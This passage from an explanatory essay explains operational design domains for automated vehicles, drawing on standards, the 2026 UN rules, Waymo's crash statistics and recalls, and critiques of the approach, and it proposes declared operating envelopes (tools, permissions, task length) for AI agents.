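# Operational design domains from automated driving as a template for AI agent safety claims

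## What an operational design domain is, and what an AI agent is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a manufacturer has designed an automated driving feature for, such as road type, area, speed, weather and light. ODDs exist because automated systems have limits. For example, a company that runs driverless taxis in one city writes down the streets, speeds and weather it has designed for, gathers evidence about those conditions, and claims safety only for them. Builders of automated ships, trains and farm robots use the same approach.

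An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. Agents raise a similar difficulty to automated cars because nobody can test an agent on everything people may ask of it, so a claim that it is safe in general has little support. A bounded safety claim, which covers only stated conditions, might have more. For example, a developer could claim that an agent is acceptably safe with specified tools and accounts, on tasks up to a specified length. Several writers have proposed extending ODDs to AI in general. Whether the extension works depends on what an ODD does for a car.

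### Conditions on paper and conditions on the road

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the wording of the 2018 edition, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". A note mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

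An ODD applies to a feature, so one car can have several ODDs. Its motorway feature may need a divided road and dry weather, while its parking feature needs neither. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also treats the well-known levels of automation as descriptions of features, because a feature may not always be engaged or even available.

The phrase "designed to function" describes only what the engineers intended, so a manufacturer could include heavy snow in the ODD of a car that drives badly in it. Showing that the car is safe in heavy snow requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, here the ODD.

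An ODD also differs from the conditions a vehicle meets at a given moment, which engineers sometimes call the current operational domain. A robotaxi designed for light rain can set out in light rain and be in a cloudburst ten minutes later, though its ODD hasn't changed. An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop meeting those in the ODD. It can happen even when the car is stationary, for example if fog rolls in while it waits at a red light.

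Someone or something has to measure the conditions to notice when the car leaves its operational design domain. "Light rain", for example, must become a figure that a sensor or a weather service can supply. Some limits are easy to check, such as whether the car is in the right district, which a map and a satellite fix can show, while others are hard, such as whether the road surface ahead has begun to freeze. A limit that nobody can check while the car is driving still narrows the written safety claim, but it cannot trigger a response.

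### How an ODD is put together

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives manufacturers a common way to sort these conditions into three top-level groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The table applies these groups to an imaginary robotaxi, with invented figures.

| Group | What belongs in it | Sample entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
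| Scenery | Zones, roads and lanes, junctions, bridges and tunnels, road works | Mapped streets in one city with limits up to 40 mph; no level crossings; no road works that close a mapped lane |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust and smoke, light, connectivity | Day or night; rain up to 5 mm an hour; visibility of at least 150 metres; no snow or ice; a working mobile connection |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle's own motion | Ordinary city traffic with cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 40 mph; no junctions where police direct traffic by hand |

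ODDs vary widely in breadth. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, contrasts a low-speed shuttle with a motorway driving feature. The shuttle keeps to set urban routes but has to handle pedestrians and cyclists, while the motorway feature is confined to a four-lane divided road in dry conditions. Each vehicle's ODD determines which scenarios it may encounter, and therefore which ones its testers need to cover.

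Whoever writes an ODD must also decide whether unlisted conditions count as inside or outside it. The table, for example, has no entry for horses. If unlisted conditions are outside, a robotaxi leaves its ODD whenever it encounters a mounted police officer. This convention is safer but causes more stops. If they are inside, the manufacturer has claimed that the robotaxi can handle horses, perhaps without ever testing it with them.

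### From engagement to a standstill

Before the sample robotaxi drives itself, its software checks that present conditions are within the ODD. It compares the car's position with the map and the rainfall with the limit, and it checks the mobile connection. If all of these pass, the automated driving system (ADS) can engage. The ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged, including steering, braking and watching the road.

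The ADS then has to keep making this comparison for the whole trip. Sometimes it can learn in advance that it is about to leave its ODD. CEDR, the association of European road directors, examined scenarios involving bad weather, road works, traffic jams and tunnels. In nearly all of them, the ADS receives word of a local condition further down the road, so it can assess the condition and either hand over to a driver in good time or avoid having to hand over. When there is no warning, such as when a water main bursts under the next junction, the ADS has to detect the change with its own sensors after it has happened.

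When a vehicle leaves its ODD, the fallback is for a person to take over the driving, or for the person or the system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Reasons for it include leaving the ODD, mechanical breakdown, ADS failure and a driver ignoring a request to take over.

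The whole scheme depends on this last step, which is also the least settled. A car can stop in a live traffic lane, on a narrow shoulder or in a car park, and these are not equally safe. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank such places and to define an "attainable" minimal risk condition separately from an "expected" one. J3016 allows the characteristics of the stop to vary with the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time.

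The UN rules adopted in June 2026 use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". They specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under draft guidance summarised by the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS guidance and interpretation document*), the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and stopping in the lane is one of the possible end states. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April 2026 that the regulatory text requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the text does not define. On that reading, a car that stops just past a blind bend would comply with the rule. In September, the United Kingdom circulated a paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), with open questions about the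 definition, the risk assessment behind it and what must happen once the vehicle has stopped.

### Who owns the fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying degrees of help and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task. Rules on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, make the same distinction. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can handle every situation reasonably expected inside its operational design domain without the driver's input.

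When a driving system reaches the limits of what it can handle, a human is responsible for the fallback at Level 3, and the system is responsible at Level 4. The earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), describes a Level 3 system that can drive within its ODD but may be unable to handle the fallback in every situation. It therefore issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user is expected to take over, and to bring the car to a minimal risk condition if that seems necessary. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition itself, so a passenger may sleep or the car may carry no one.

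Level 4 is therefore full automation within a limited set of conditions. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes Level 4 vehicles as needing no human intervention to operate within their ODD. Outside it, the system has to be able to stop, but nobody claims that it can drive. Only Level 5 removes this limit, covering roughly whatever roads and conditions a human driver could manage. The levels don't rank driving skill. A shuttle that drives round one campus at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that drives itself down a motorway at 130 km/h is Level 3 if it needs a person ready to take over.

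Regulators want Level 3 systems to have a fallback besides the human, because a person who has stopped watching the road is a poor emergency driver. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, requires the system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it. SAE has proposed similar wording for the UN guidance. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after an ODD exit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council proposed more detailed requirements in October 2026. The system would escalate its warnings to an unresponsive user, release control gradually, and take it back if the user was not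 controlling the car safely. If there was too little time for a handover, it would go straight to a mitigated risk condition.

### The form of the claim

Stripped of its engineering, the safety claim that an ODD supports is a conditional: if conditions C hold, the risk of harm per unit of exposure is at most r. In symbols,

R(C) = (expected harms while C holds) ÷ (exposure while C holds) ≤ r.

For the sample robotaxi, C is the table above. Harm might mean a crash that injures someone, and exposure might mean the miles driven with the ADS engaged. All three must be defined before any evidence can be used to test the claim. People tend to forget exposure. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told the American regulator that nobody can make an informed judgement of safety from crash counts without a denominator such as miles travelled. Waymo, the robotaxi company whose crash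 record is the best-known test of a bounded claim, reports its crashes per million miles.

C must also be fixed in advance because a manufacturer could otherwise redraw the ODD after each crash to exclude it, which would make the claim true of any car. Consumer Reports wants every crash report to show whether the ADS was operating outside its ODD, and that check is useful only if the ODD was on file before the crash.

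When C fails, the conditional gives no bound whatever. The risk might be slightly above r or a thousand times r, and the claim would be equally true in both cases. A passenger or a pedestrian, though, is exposed to the total. If q is the share of exposure that falls outside C, then

total risk = (1 − q) × R(C) + q × R(not C).

Suppose a car meets its limit exactly, so that R(C) = r, but drives one mile in a thousand outside its ODD, where it is a thousand times more dangerous. Its overall risk is then 1.999r. The claim is still correct, but the car is about twice as dangerous as a reader of the claim would suppose.

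This is why the safety argument has to include the fallback. A Level 4 car should spend almost no time driving outside its ODD, only the seconds between an exit and a standstill, plus any time after an exit it fails to detect. The conditional claim therefore needs additional claims about how often exits happen, how reliably the system detects them, and how risky the stop itself is. Narrowing C does not eliminate exits. A robotaxi confined to dry daylight may have a lower R(C), but it will reach the edge of its ODD every time it rains.

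### What the UN rules of 2026 require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. There are two texts because each falls under a separate treaty. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

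According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft GTR from March, three months before the vote, a manufacturer must describe its system's ODD: geographic limits, road type, road condition and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic it may meet. These categories largely match those in ISO 34503, except that the draft GTR lists geography separately. The manufacturer must then present a safety case, arguing from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its intended scope. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

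The remaining two requirements concern the manufacturer more than the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of auditable company processes that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its service. It also has to monitor its vehicles in use and report safety-relevant occurrences. According to Consumer Reports, the draft has three tiers of reporting: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the audited management system, continuous monitoring, and an on-board data recorder among the duties in the adopted rules. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) confirms that the rules rest on a safety case. Late edits in June changed Regulation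 185's provisions on fallback and data recording (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

None of this sets a value for r. The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and it generally uses a competent and careful human driver as the standard. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that driver is a general concept, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it, with no single approach presumed better. The omission was deliberate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Consumer Reports objected that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without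 objective criteria, and that a safety case could become a documentation exercise if no independent party evaluates it. The objection seems right, though limited. A regulator who receives a claim without a value for r has to judge the argument, and needs the staff to do so.

The two texts have limited legal force. Regulation 185 will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, six months after the UN notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of them object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month. The GTR binds no country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and to give written reasons if it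 finds that it cannot. Sidley thinks that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

Work on the rules continues, and one item under discussion concerns driving systems that are more like language models. Japan has asked how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. In its paper, also in the GlobalAutoRegs listing, Japan raises concerns that there is limited insight into how such a model reaches a decision and that its behaviour is difficult to reproduce after an accident.

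### What an AI agent is

For an agent, the equivalent of the ODD would be an operating envelope, the declared limits within which a safety claim should hold. The envelope consists of the agent's tools, its permissions, the length of its tasks and the setting it works in.

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The model can do nothing else on its own, so surrounding software turns its output into actions. The software gives the model a task and descriptions of the available functions. The model's output can then include a request, in a fixed format, to call one of these functions. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer, the software reaches a limit, or a person intervenes.

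An agent that handles complaints for an online shop might receive a message from a customer whose parcel never came. The model first outputs a request to search the order records for the customer's address, and the software returns an order worth £40. A second request fetches the carrier's tracking page, which shows the parcel as lost. A third issues a refund, and a fourth sends the customer an email. Each request depends on the result of the last one, so nobody wrote out this sequence in advance, and a different tracking page would have led to different requests.

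The four functions (search records, fetch a page, issue a refund, send an email) are the agent's tool set. Permissions are the data, accounts and operations that those tools are authorised to reach. For example, the search tool might be allowed to read orders but not alter them, the refund tool to issue no more than £50, and the email tool to write only to customers with an open complaint. Any description of an agent needs to list tools and permissions separately, because the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its permissions. A file-editing tool can do very little damage if it can reach only an empty test folder, but it could take the business offline if it can edit the shop's live website.

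The reliability of a limit also depends on where it is enforced. A payment system that rejects refunds above £50 enforces the cap whatever text the model produces, while a cap written only in the model's instructions holds as long as the model follows them. Because the model is only one of an agent's components, two companies can build very different agents on the same model, such as one that drafts replies for a clerk to approve and one that sends money.

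Task length is how long an agent works before a checkpoint, such as a review by a person. Three common measures are the number of steps, the elapsed time, and the time a skilled person would need for the same work. These measures can differ widely. An agent might take 200 steps and twelve minutes to do a job that would take a programmer a day, then spend six hours on a single step while it waits for a test to finish. A one-hour limit would allow the first job if it applied to elapsed time but forbid it if it applied to the programmer's time, so anyone setting a limit has to specify the measure.

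## How well bounded safety claims have worked in automated driving

The strongest published evidence for a bounded safety claim comes from Waymo. Its latest figures as of late November 2026 cover the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company also issued at least five recalls, mostly for kinds of failure that rarely show up in an injury rate.

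### What Waymo's figures cover

The rounded rates don't show how few serious crashes Waymo had. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, or 95%, which implies it had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. One more serious crash would raise Waymo's rate by about a third, though ten more would still leave it far below the human rate. Injury crashes of any severity are more common, so they give a steadier estimate. Waymo had 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a difference.

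| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | All injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 |
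| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 |

A count of zero serious crashes is weak evidence of safety where human drivers would have had only a few. Human drivers covering Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would have had about two, so a fleet no safer than they are could easily have had none.

The human crash rates in the table differ widely between cities. A driver in San Francisco is almost four times as likely per mile to be in a serious crash as one in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Waymo therefore starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use.

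It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is then two. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Without this adjustment, a taxi service that concentrates on busy districts would look less safe than it is.

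Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes of any severity, because a federal estimate found that people don't report 32% of them to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, and this omission, if anything, favours the human drivers.

The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo still cannot match the benchmark to the time of day its cars drive, even though human crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for judging how robotaxis affect a city's roads today, but it is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules.

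The comparison excludes freeways on both sides. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles so far for a separate statistical result. The data also lack snow, because the cities covered get hardly any. The 95% reduction therefore applies only to surface streets in five mostly warm urban areas. Scaling that figure up or down cannot produce an estimate for a freeway in Phoenix, let alone a country road in Minnesota.

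Within those limits, Waymo counts more crashes than a purely conditional claim would require. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, except those in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked. It counts a crash even if the rain had become too heavy for the ODD. The result is closer to the total risk on these streets than to the risk while conditions C hold. It includes cases where another driver hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road, but not cases where a stopped Waymo delays an ambulance without a crash.

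### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large reduction in earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Its cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

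Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers had to decide which crashes to count. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, which left 736 from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these. Waymo accounted for 89 of the crashes in that 22%, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human supervising.

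The results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reported there, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and covered an earlier period. The two overall reductions for injuries, 81% and 82%, are close.

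IIHS's analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports from the companies and on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't share theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Its president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thought the federal reporting system was too weak to monitor a large expansion.

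Together, the two analyses are good evidence that a company can choose a set of streets and correctly claim that its automated vehicles are safer there than human drivers.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

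Waymo responded the same day by narrowing its "approved scope of operation". It used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo told the regulator that it was still developing the final remedy.

This is an ODD working as its designers intend. Waymo owned every car, so it could apply the new limit to the whole fleet within hours, long before its engineers could teach the software to handle water. However, the car had detected the hazard and lacked the right response to it, so the failure had little to do with a badly drawn boundary. The Next Web attributed the inadequate response to a decision system with no hard-stop rule for water in the car's path.

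The new limit failed in Atlanta after a month. More than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, and several Waymos got stuck, although only one needed recovery (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* explains that a Waymo car reached the flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, and that Waymo relies on those alerts to plan its operations. Waymo wanted to keep its cars out of deep water, but the condition it could check in advance was the forecast.

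Waymo then stopped service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Riders in Atlanta waited a week for it to resume. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service cannot avoid bad weather for ever because the rest of the world has to function in it.

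The final remedy still appears to be missing. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report, but no such report had come to light by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Waymo kept suspending service. It halted rides across the Bay Area during a storm on 18 November (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). That morning, one of its cars had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco, which was better than driving in but blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

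### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so any reasonable ODD for a city taxi would include them. Yet in the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove past while the signals were still on.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for school buses and staying out of their way. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. Waymo describes this mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

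The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the fault in October, sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Announcing the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that the company had to recognise when its cars' behaviour should be better (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). NHTSA wanted more details by January, and its investigation was still open the following May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

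No limit on roads, speed or weather would have prevented these violations, because the streets and the law were the same in September as in July and only the software had changed. A bounded safety claim therefore has to name the version of the system as well as the conditions, and each new version requires checking again whether the old evidence still applies.

Waymo's crash rate is poorly suited to detecting this kind of change. Most of Waymo's analysis pools all driverless miles to date, across many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. A release that made the cars somewhat worse for two months could have little visible effect on that average. In this case, field monitoring and an analysis of passed buses revealed the fault. These methods can detect dangerous behaviour before it injures anyone.

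### A limit that drivers could ignore

Waymo can enforce its ODD because it runs the taxis. A company that sells cars with driver assistance leaves buyers to decide whether to stay within the ODD, and may only print the limits in the manual.

The long dispute over Tesla's Autopilot began with a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Joshua Brown was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on a highway with cross traffic when his Tesla hit a lorry turning across his path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend safety changes but not require them, found that Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

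The other five manufacturers replied, but Tesla had still sent no formal response in early 2020, when the NTSB published its findings on further fatal Autopilot crashes. One of them, in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled Brown's. In both, a lorry was crossing the highway, and Autopilot had engaged on a road outside its intended conditions. Tesla told investigators that ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

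Tesla's position has some logic, since a human who is responsible for the driving at every moment could also be responsible for judging whether the road is suitable. But the same driver is supposed to be the fallback, and a system that works well for hours on a road it wasn't designed for gives that driver reason to stop paying attention. The car also had satellite positioning and a map, so road type was among the easier limits to enforce.

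NHTSA, which can require recalls, opened its own investigation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and added more warnings and driver attention checks, but it did not confine the steering feature to the roads it was meant for. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It opened a new inquiry at the same time, partly because cars with the updated software were still crashing.

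Those 13 crashes aren't comparable with Waymo's figures because they have no mileage attached, and because misuse included inattention on suitable roads as well as use on unsuitable ones. The episode does show that for years Tesla could describe the intended conditions to its customers while selling a car that let them ignore them, and that the NTSB could only object.

A robotaxi's limits have more force in California because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the ODD as part of the permit, and operating outside it would put the permit at risk. Waymo told the state's public utilities commission that the DMV approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025.

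### Doubts about the description itself

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Philippa Ryan and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, question whether an ODD describes the right thing. They point out that people write an ODD in human terms, such as rain, lane markings and cyclists, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The network's performance may depend on patterns that nobody would think to list. They give the example of an image-recognition program that labelled a piece of street art as a bus. A test engineer would probably have described the scene as an ordinary street in clear weather and good light.

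In 2018, a self-driving car still in development killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept changing how it classified her, and each time it discarded information about where she was heading. Any list of road users would include both pedestrians and bicycles, but such a list helps little when the software can't settle on a category for what it detects.

Ryan and McDermid argue that adding detail to an ODD may make matters worse by giving engineers false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find the conditions in which it works, then design monitors and safeguards for the conditions in which it doesn't. They describe this as a position, have no experiment to support it, and say they are unsure how feasible it is. They also recognise that each retraining may change the network's real limits, so the probing would have to be repeated.

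Waymo's recalls partly support the argument about translating between human and machine descriptions. Its cars sometimes failed to recognise freeway construction zones, which fits the argument well. But the car in San Antonio did detect the flood, and the school-bus fault lay in how the software weighed one aim against another, so even a perfect translation would not have prevented either failure.

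Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, is more concerned with failures nobody anticipates. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she notes that a self-driving car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle. She also describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models.

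Her clearest example of an unforeseen failure involves Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, a crash that many experts had thought nearly impossible for a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded its data. Anyone checking the conditions against an ODD would have found no problem, since buses, including long ones, are normal on city streets.

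Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's later figures don't support this for crashes that cause injury. It reports 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. But this is the smallest improvement among the crash types Waymo lists, and these crashes make up about half of all its injury crashes. Cummings still wants operating boundaries, but she wants regulators to set them and issue permits accordingly, because she doesn't trust companies to do it alone.

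Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that how quickly a company can run out of surprises depends on how they are distributed, not just on how often they occur. Suppose two fleets each meet an unhandled event once per million miles, and their engineers permanently fix every kind of event the first time it happens. One fleet faces ten kinds of event, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 50 million miles it has almost certainly met them all, and its rate of surprises has dropped by more than 99%. The other faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After the same distance it has met and fixed about 50 of them, and its rate has dropped by 0.5%.

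The second fleet's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of the total comes from a huge number of individually rare events. All of these can happen inside the ODD. For example, a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can happen inside the ODD because it doesn't change the streets or the weather. Narrowing the ODD helps only if the rare events cluster in the part that the company removes.

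Koopman is right that a heavy tail of surprises limits improvement, but the tail doesn't determine how safe a fleet will be when improvement stops. If most surprises end in a stalled car or a traffic citation, a fleet could keep meeting new ones forever and still injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's record looks roughly like this so far. Koopman's argument does give strong reason to doubt that the failures will soon run out, or that a long run without disasters proves the engineers have thought of everything.

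### Whether revision is an adequate reply

Defenders of ODDs can accept nearly all of this and reply that a bounded claim is supposed to change. When a failure appears, the company removes the affected conditions from the ODD, repairs the system and later restores the conditions. A company that claims general safety has no specific conditions to remove. The flood restrictions took effect within a day, faster than any software fix could have.

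Waymo's year on the freeways is a harder test of this reply because Waymo restored freeway driving as well as withdrawing it. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then returned to the freeways. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards.

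The earlier measure did not prevent Waymo's cars from having eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None led to a collision or injury. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

The California DMV then changed the boundary by barring Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV called the driverless operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that similar incidents in May had led to earlier restrictions and corrections. The order covered only California, but Waymo withdrew from freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo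 told Paoletto that it would use the pause to evaluate its performance (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed-lane problem, for which the only remedy so far was staying off freeways. A second recall that day concerned cars that had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, for which a software fix was already in place.

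The reply therefore holds only for withdrawing a condition, which is quick and needs little evidence, provided the company can detect or predict the condition and controls the vehicles. Restoring the condition requires evidence that the repair works, and that evidence is slow to gather when failures are rare. More than three months passed between the June return and the first of the incidents in October, so a company reviewing its freeway record in September might reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

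Each revision of an ODD also has to be recorded, or Waymo could remove the closed-lane incidents from its record by declaring freeways outside its ODD. The old failures should still count against the old claim, and the new claim should be judged on miles driven after the change. It also matters who decides when the ODD can expand again. In June, Waymo decided this for its freeway service. Under the November order, the restriction stays in place in California until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

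## The case for declaring an operating envelope for AI systems

Waymo's crash rates can be checked against a claim because the company first chose the streets its cars would drive on. Advocates of operating envelopes think most AI safety assessments skip this step. An auditor might test a language model for bias, or for how often it produces abusive text, and publish a score without knowing whether the model will be used to write advertisements or triage hospital patients.

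### Why the use has to come first

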